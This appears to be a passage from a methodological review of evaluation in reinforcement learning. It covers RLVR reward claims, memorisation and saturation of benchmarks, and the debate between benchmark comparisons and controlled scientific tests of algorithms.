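Several surprising claims about RLVR came mainly from Qwen models doing mathematics, including the claims that random rewards and a single training question work well. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, tested them on other combinations of model and task. They measured how well a model already suits a task by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. From $n$ samples per question, of which $c_i$ are correct on question $i$, they estimate it as the average over questions of

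$$1 - \binom{n-c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a question on 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts (pass@8). A high pass@k with a low single-attempt score means the model can solve the questions, but not reliably.

Some of their scores with random and correct rewards follow, in percent. SynLogic consists of generated logic puzzles, and Operation is the part of KOR-Bench that tests newly defined mathematical operations.

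| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

Training with correct rewards always gave the best results. Random rewards helped mostly where Wu and colleagues had classed the model as well suited to the task, though Qwen's gain on SynLogic was an exception. Training on one question followed the same pattern, with Qwen reaching 65.2% on MATH-500 but 0.8% on SynLogic.

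*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposed memorised test questions as a rival explanation for the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving the models only the first 60% of each question. Qwen completed 21% of the MATH-500 questions word for word, and Llama completed 4%. Neither model could complete any of the Operation questions, yet random rewards improved both models' results on them. Random rewards can therefore help without memorisation, though memorisation may still contribute to the gains on MATH-500.

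The size of the effect is harder to trust. Wu and colleagues' baseline for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 is 40.8%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%, which is higher than the score after training with random rewards. Part of the measured improvement may again be recovery from a bad test setup. Similarly, Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that familiarising models with a task before scoring them removed most of the gap between fine-tuned models and their starting models on reasoning tasks.

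Researchers should test a new training method in at least two model families, on at least one task that the starting model does badly.

### Which questions count as hard

Some researchers also make claims about individual questions. An earlier 2026 paper identified a set of "unlearnable" questions, which a model occasionally solves but hardly improves on. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 MATH problems and five training runs.

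Average reward did rise more slowly on the questions labelled unlearnable, by 0.04 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.11 on learnable questions and 0.38 on easy ones. But the list of unlearnable questions depended heavily on the rule for excluding questions. The published rule excluded any question that earned no reward in at least one run, which left 74 on the list. Excluding only those that earned no reward in every run left 228.

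Much of the instability comes from labelling questions from only a few answers. Suppose a question counts as hard when the model solves at most 10% of attempts. With eight attempts, the model has to fail all of them, and a model with a true success rate of 20% will do that 17% of the time. Chakma and colleagues measured agreement between two labellings by dividing the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. Agreement was 0.63 with 8 attempts per question and 0.73 with 16. They estimate that reaching 0.80 takes about 40 attempts and 0.90 about 242, though the last figure is an extrapolation.

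The published rule gets worse as training runs are added, because a question stays on the list only if it looks hard in every run. With many runs, only questions the model never solves would remain, and the rule then removes those because the model earns no reward on them. Pooling the attempts from all runs and applying the threshold once is better.

Training methods that use such labels may still work. Chakma and colleagues compared a version that removed 5% of the usable training signal with one that removed 28%. The resulting models differed by less than one point, although the experiment was too small to show that they were equivalent. The experiments used only one very small model, so the required number of attempts will differ in other settings.

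### What the benchmarks can still show in late 2026

All the mathematics tests above are too easy to separate the strongest current models. Academic laboratories mostly train much smaller ones, for which some of the tests remain useful:

| Test | Still informative in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Hardly. Small models score around 90% before training, so it mainly catches broken training runs. |
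| MATH and MATH-500 | Only for weak starting models. Small reasoning models get 85–91% of the problems they finish right, and Qwen2.5 has memorised part of MATH-500. |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Barely. Each has 30 questions, and newer models may have seen them in training. |
| AMC 2023 | No. It has 40 questions, and Qwen2.5 can complete a third of them from a partial prompt. |
| DeepScaler | As training data. It draws on public competitions, including AIME, so it makes a poor independent test. |
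| HeadQA | Possibly, for small models, once someone has measured the baselines again. |
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge | Not for the strongest models. For small ones, yes, if the extractor accepts unboxed answers. |
| SynLogic | Yes, for small models. It has plenty of room for improvement, and a program can generate new puzzles. |
| KOR-Bench Operation | For small models, as a check on memorisation, though trained models already exceed 80%. |

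New questions are the best protection against memorisation, so Yang assembled 276 recent contest problems, some of them published after every model in the study was released.

### What a precise claim has to specify

"Our method improves reasoning" leaves most of this open. Suppose a laboratory has a variant of GRPO, called M, which it has developed on Qwen models. Before running the final experiment, it could write:

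> Models trained with M answer at least 3 more test questions per hundred correctly than models trained with GRPO. Both methods start from the same published weights of *this model* and use the same training questions, checker and number of updates. Each trained model gets one attempt per question and up to 32,000 tokens, at least as many as in training. The 600 test problems were published after the starting model's training data ended. The 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above 3 points and accounts for the choice of questions and the variation between ten training runs of each method.

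The laboratory also has to publish the prompt, temperature, top-p, software, hardware and extractor, and say how it chose them. It should choose them separately for M, GRPO and the untrained model, using questions outside the test and the same effort for each. The untrained model's score matters even though the claim compares M with GRPO, because a better prompt might raise it as much as training does. In that case, M may be a good way to change the model's habits, but the laboratory hasn't shown that it improves reasoning.

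To show that M teaches the model to solve problems it previously could not, the laboratory would also have to sample the starting model many times on each problem, with enough tokens to finish, and then check the apparent new successes with fresh samples. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up when resampled or read.

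## Whether benchmark comparisons should be the main evidence

All the work on algorithm X so far, from tuning PPO fairly to planning 188 training runs, has been meant to show that X scores higher than PPO. Some researchers think the field relies too heavily on such experiments. Jordan, White and colleagues argue that rigorous comparisons require too much computation, and that even a sound one shows which algorithm scored higher but not why. They conclude that benchmark comparisons should not be the only evidence for an algorithm.

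To see how common such comparisons are, they searched the papers of the NeurIPS 2022 conference for reinforcement learning and found 188. They set aside 44 that were mainly theoretical and recorded which kinds of experiment the other 144 contained:

| Kind of experiment | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking: comparing two or more methods on one or more environments | 131 | 91% |
| Ablation: changing hyperparameters or components to see how performance responds | 73 | 51% |
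| Qualitative illustration | 49 | 34% |
| Scientific testing: experiments designed to show how an algorithm works | 51 | 35% |

At least 38 of the 51 papers with a scientific test also had a benchmark comparison, so few authors treat the two as alternatives. The 35% share for scientific tests may be too low. In the main text, Jordan and colleagues say that measuring an algorithm's sensitivity to a hyperparameter can be a scientific test, but in their survey they count such experiments as ablations. Counting papers with either a scientific test or an ablation would put the share between 51% and 86%, depending on how many had both.

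### Races and controlled experiments

The term "scientific testing" comes from operations research. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, complained that most experiments on algorithms resembled track meets. A researcher races a new algorithm against known ones on standard problems and publishes if it wins. He called this *competitive testing*. In *scientific testing*, a researcher tests a hypothesis about what makes an algorithm work with a controlled experiment that could refute it.

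Hooker's example is the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every logical formula in a list true. A common algorithm picks a variable, tries it as true and then as false, simplifies the formulas each time, and repeats. This builds a tree of smaller problems, and the size of the tree depends on the rule for picking the next variable. Hooker and a colleague tested two explanations of why some rules do better. The first was that good rules lead to smaller problems that are likely to have a solution, but the rules that should have done best under this explanation did not do so in experiments. The second was that good rules simplify the formulas as much as possible, and the experimental results matched its predictions about which rules would do best.

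The researchers deliberately used plain code so that nothing would obscure the effect of the rule. Hooker remarks that by the usual standards the study contributed nothing, because faster programs already existed.

Hooker also argued that standard problems and algorithms are selected to suit each other. A problem usually enters the literature in a paper whose algorithm solves it well. Later algorithms get published if they do well on the same problems, and an algorithm with different strengths looks like a failure. He would keep benchmarks for developing finished products and use controlled experiments for research.

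He expected scientific testing to remove the problem of fair comparison, because coding skill and computer speed would no longer matter. That is true for satisfiability, where a slow program and a fast one build the same search tree if they follow the same rule. It is much less true in reinforcement learning, where small details of the code change what the agent learns. PPO without the nine additions that Engstrom and colleagues found is a different algorithm, so a researcher who tests a "plain" version may be explaining the behaviour of an algorithm nobody uses.

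### A scientific test of exploration

Jordan and colleagues demonstrate the approach on two ways of making an agent explore. One adds a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has rarely tried:

$$\text{bonus}(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\eta(s,a)}}$$

Here $\eta(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The other method starts episodes in states the agent has seldom visited, with probability

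$$\mu(s) = \frac{1/\eta(s)}{\sum_{s'} 1/\eta(s')}$$

where $\eta(s)$ counts visits to state $s$ and the sum covers only visited states. If an agent has visited three states 1, 10 and 100 times, it starts in them about 90%, 9% and 1% of the time.

They added these methods to Sarsa(λ), an older learning algorithm, in a small grid of four rooms. One goal lies 10 steps from the start and pays 5, and another lies 17 steps away and pays 10. A third of the time, the agent moves as if it had picked one of the other three actions. They asked three questions and averaged 100 runs for each condition:

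| Question | What they varied | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a larger bonus make the agent explore more? | $\beta$, with six values from 0 to 5 | How evenly the agent spreads its visits over states and actions (entropy) | Yes, strongly at first and more weakly later |
| Do restarts take the agent to distant states more than bonuses alone do? | Restarts on or off, the chance of a random move, and $\beta$ | Share of time in the far room | Yes, in every condition |
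| Do exploration methods improve the policy everywhere, or only in states the agent often visits? | The exploration method | Distance of the policy's values from the best achievable, over all states | They improve it more widely, especially with restarts |

The experiment with $\beta$ showed that the right value depends on the size of the environment's own rewards. With $\beta = 5$, the first try of an action earns a bonus of 5, as much as reaching the nearer goal, and the hundredth try still earns 0.5. These agents practically ignored the goals until the bonus had faded. With too small a $\beta$, agents settled for the nearer goal. This suggests looking for a rule that adjusts $\beta$ automatically. A benchmark ranking with one hand-tuned value would only have shown whether that value worked.

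The result about the far room is less informative, because the restart rule is designed to put the agent in rarely visited states. Once the agent has found the far room, many episodes will start there.

For the third question, they measured

$$\lVert v^{\pi} - v^{*} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_s \big(v^{\pi}(s) - v^{*}(s)\big)^2}$$

where $v^{\pi}(s)$ is the return the learned policy can expect from state $s$, and $v^{*}(s)$ is the best return available to an agent that must act randomly 2% of the time. Restarts did about as well as starting each episode in a state picked uniformly at random, so a wide range of starting states probably does most of the work. None of the methods came close to the best values. Jordan and colleagues suspect that the fixed learning rate was partly to blame, but they left that for another experiment.

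Restarts are possible only in a simulator, so an engineer with a working robot could not use the method that did best here. Go-Explore, an Atari agent built on restarts, raised the same issue. Vandergrift and colleagues recall that some researchers called its restarts cheating, and they think nobody would have complained if its developers had said they were solving a simulator.

### Learning from a worn-out benchmark

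A benchmark is *saturated* when further gains on it are hard to obtain or no longer mean much. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that people regard as solved now that models classify about 99.87% of them correctly. Castro says many researchers see the ALE the same way. Agents beat the human reference even with the two hours of play that Atari 100k allows, so authors have a reason to move to newer suites where they can show improvements more easily.

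Castro admits that the ALE might no longer be useful if the only aim were to play Atari well. But researchers can still use it to study how algorithms behave. His experiment varying DQN's frame skip and frame stacking did not identify a winner, but it showed how strongly the agent depends on settings that many papers leave out.

He also sees advantages in an old benchmark. Reviewers know the games well enough to judge a surprising result. Professional designers made the games for people to enjoy, so no reinforcement learning researcher shaped the rewards to suit a method. Others have built versions that hide part of the screen, describe the screen as a list of objects, or accept continuous joystick movements. The continuous version runs on the same emulator as the original, so a researcher can change the type of action without changing the game.

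This is a convincing case for keeping the ALE, but Hooker's point about selection still applies. The games' designers knew nothing about DQN, but researchers have spent more than a decade building algorithms on those games. A pattern found on Atari may hold only for algorithms selected for doing well on Atari, so researchers need to check it on a different family of tasks.

Castro takes part of his argument from Herrmann, Lange and colleagues' *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024). They distinguish *confirmatory* research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, from *exploratory* research, which looks for patterns and suggests hypotheses. In their view, most machine learning papers present exploratory work as if it were confirmatory. The developers of a new method choose the datasets, know their own method best, and have good reason to want it to win.

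Herrmann and colleagues want more papers that explore openly, without having to beat anything, and more *neutral comparisons*, in which people who know all the methods about equally well compare existing ones using a design fixed beforehand. They cite a study of methods for predicting survival times, in which almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the measure and the way of combining scores. They warn that adding significance tests to a biased comparison does little to help, partly because the tests assume a random sample from a population, and nobody has defined the population of tasks.

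Herrmann and colleagues support part of Jordan and colleagues' argument, but they also ask for more benchmarking by people who did not develop the methods being compared. X's developers cannot make a neutral comparison of X with PPO, but they can settle the design in advance and release enough for another laboratory to repeat the comparison.

### What shared benchmarks have achieved

No published reply seems to challenge Jordan and colleagues directly. The closest is *On RL Stagnation*, a blog post answering a different paper, *Towards Deployable RL*. *Towards Deployable RL* blamed stagnation in the field on five research practices, including overfitting to particular benchmarks, and urged researchers to solve practical challenges instead. *On RL Stagnation* accepts that all five contribute but denies that they explain the stagnation.

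The fuller defence comes from people writing about machine learning as a whole. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the field's rapid progress to researchers sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun in minutes, and competing on challenges with an agreed task, a measure and a public leaderboard. He calls this combination *frictionless reproducibility*. Researchers can repeat a new result, change one thing, see whether the score rises, and publish the change for others to build on.

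Donoho, a statistician, says he came to believe in the third practice, the challenge, against his own inclinations. Without a challenge, researchers can repeat an analysis, but few do because they have no shared target. A challenge reduces a contribution to one number that anyone can reproduce, which gives the community a reason to check it. Checking an explanation takes much more judgement. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* goes further, calling the benchmark the only mechanism that moderates a field in which researchers otherwise do as they like. If so, dropping benchmarks would leave little to stop plausible but untested explanations from spreading.

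Hardt adds that model rankings from these competitions carry over to other datasets. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he reports that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also retrained the main ImageNet-era networks on ImageNot, a set of noisy web images made to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size, and the order stayed the same. People could therefore try ideas on small images, with less compute, and scale up the ones that worked best.

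Donoho's evidence is historical, and it cannot separate the effect of leaderboards from that of money. He acknowledges that companies put billions of dollars into deep learning and might have got similar progress from other methods. He also concedes that random tweaks can win a close competition by luck, and he relies on the community's later scrutiny to identify such wins.

Much of his argument carries over to claims about a single trained policy, because anyone can download the policy, run it for 10,000 episodes and check the score. A claim about an algorithm is harder to check because it requires training again, perhaps dozens of times. Reinforcement learning leaderboard scores therefore often take a lot of computation to reproduce, so the field has the competition without the easy verification that makes it useful.

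Hardt's argument carries over less well to reinforcement learning. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) accepts it for models trained on the same data and ranked across related tasks, but reinforcement learning agents collect their own data. Hardt says that the stability of ImageNet rankings does not extend to language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks, as a suite of 57 Atari games also does. The available evidence from reinforcement learning is not encouraging either. Voelcker and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms changed between two versions of Hopper, and concluded that researchers should study benchmarking itself scientifically.

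### Whether rigorous comparisons cost too much

Jordan and colleagues say that rigorous benchmarking is impractical unless each run takes a few minutes and the researcher has thousands of processor cores. Whether this holds depends on how long each run takes. Ranking their eight algorithms on 14 environments with 1,000 runs each takes 112,000 runs. On 100 cores, that would take about 19 hours at one minute per run, but more than 15 months at ten hours per run.

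The computation needed for rigorous comparisons is manageable for small, fast tasks. Jordan and colleagues made about 37 million runs to establish the true performance of their algorithms, and Adkins and colleagues trained PPO and its variants 4.3 million times on simulated robots. The objection that such comparisons take too much time or computation is much stronger for physical robots and for standard-length Atari, where 100 runs per game would take decades on one GPU.

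Fast simulators such as CRAX make more tasks feasible with limited compute, as long as researchers who use the simulator as a proxy use its speed to run more seeds rather than more copies of the environment for each agent. Vandergrift and colleagues point out that a single line of code often turns on the extra copies, and the experiment then takes less compute because it addresses a different question.

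The compute required also depends on the claim. X's developers need only 47 runs per algorithm on each task because they compare two algorithms and expect a gain well above their margin. Ranking several similar algorithms would take far more runs. The argument about compute therefore counts heavily against league tables, but less against a modest claim about two algorithms.

Tasks that need little compute are usually simple, and a precise ranking of algorithms on small mazes may interest nobody. Scientific tests do not avoid this problem, since the four-room grid is also a small maze.

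### Whether scientific tests need fewer runs

Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that scientific tests are not always easier to analyse statistically. Their experiment on $\beta$ tested six values with two methods and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. They fixed the rate of random actions and one other hyperparameter. They say the main effects did not depend on these choices, but they do not report a test of this.

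Testing an explanation can take more runs than ranking algorithms. The explanation is often that a component helps in one condition but not in another, such as with neural networks but not with simpler methods. Testing this takes four groups of runs, with and without the component in each condition. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and each group has $n$ runs, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{4/n}$, compared with $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ for a single gain. Detecting a difference between gains therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting a single gain of the same size, because there are twice as many groups and each needs twice as many runs.

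With $\sigma = 600$ and a true difference of 400 points, an ordinary comparison needs 36 runs per group, or 72 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test of the explanation needs 71 runs in each of four groups, or 284 in total.

Scientific tests can still require fewer runs, because the researcher chooses what to change and what to measure. An 80% chance of detecting a change of two standard deviations takes about six runs per group, compared with 64 for a change of half a standard deviation. Raising an exploration bonus from 0 to 5 might well have a large effect on how widely an agent explores, even if its effect on the return is small and noisy.

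Jordan and colleagues also suggest an experiment for someone with enough compute for only one long run. The researcher pauses training, saves the agent, switches to a different exploration method for a short time, measures how much closer the policy has come to the optimum, and then restores the saved agent and tries the next method. This takes little more compute than the original run, but it shows only how the methods behave starting from that saved agent. It also requires knowing the optimum, which nobody does in typical large environments. The environments that Ibrahim and colleagues built around a chosen optimal policy would suit it better.

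### When the explanation is wrong

In the undated slides *Scientific Experimentation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jordan asks reviewers to reject papers that contain only benchmark experiments and to ignore other reviewers who request benchmark comparisons. This position is stricter than that of the joint paper, which would keep benchmarks as a check that an idea still works outside a carefully controlled experiment.

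The slides' main example is C51, the Atari algorithm that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. Its developers expected this to give better estimates and more stable learning. It scored well in their experiments, and several successors followed, each with a richer way of representing the distribution. Later work found that predicting distributions helped only with neural networks and did worse with simpler representations. Another study suggested that the benefit actually came from the features the network learned along the way. C51's scores were sound, but its success had made an untested explanation look true.

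The C51 case also supports benchmarks, because benchmark results showed that the method was useful before anyone understood it. If reviewers had rejected every paper without a tested explanation, C51 might have appeared much later. A researcher who first tested the idea in a small grid with a table of values, as Jordan and colleagues did with exploration, might have dropped it because it does not help there. The results of a controlled experiment in a simple setting can be correct for that setting and still lead researchers to abandon a method that works at scale.

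A second example in the slides is stronger evidence against relying on benchmarks. Policy-gradient algorithms, which include PPO, learn from noisy estimates, and subtracting a *baseline*, here a prediction of the return, reduces the noise. Several papers proposed baselines that depend on the action as well as the state, and claimed both less noise and higher scores. In 2018, Tucker and colleagues measured the sources of the noise directly and found that the learned versions did not reduce it as claimed. Higher scores alone could not have refuted the explanation that these baselines worked by reducing noise.

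The exploration experiments show why such measurements also need a performance check. A larger $\beta$ always increased exploration, so someone who looked only at entropy would have recommended the largest value, which made agents ignore the goals. Jordan and colleagues avoided this mistake because they also plotted the return.

### Matching the experiment to the claim

A benchmark can also help explain an algorithm if the experiment changes one thing at a time. Engstrom and colleagues used standard simulated robots, and by training PPO and TRPO with and without the same additions, they showed where most of PPO's advantage came from. The design of an experiment therefore matters more than whether its environment is a well-known benchmark:

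| Claim | Experiment that can support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This trained policy earns this return in this simulator | Many fresh episodes with the policy frozen | Whether another training run would do as well |
| A beats B by this margin on these tasks | A benchmark comparison with fair tuning and enough runs | Why A wins, and what happens on other tasks |
| Component C causes A's advantage | Training with and without C, keeping everything else the same | How C produces the gain |
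| C works by a particular mechanism | Measuring the mechanism directly, under conditions where it should and should not operate, along with the return | Whether the mechanism matters in larger problems |
| The mechanism also works at scale | A controlled test on a larger benchmark, including tasks where it should fail | Families of tasks that nobody has tried |
| A is the best general algorithm | No experiment so far | |

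X's developers cannot replace their benchmark comparison with a scientific test, because only a comparison of returns can support their claim that X collects more return than PPO. If they also wanted to claim that X wins because it explores more widely, they would need to train a version of X with its exploration method switched off, measure how much of the range of positions and speeds each version reaches, and predict beforehand on which tasks the difference should disappear. If X without its exploration method still beat PPO by about as much, they would have to drop the explanation but could still claim that X scores higher.
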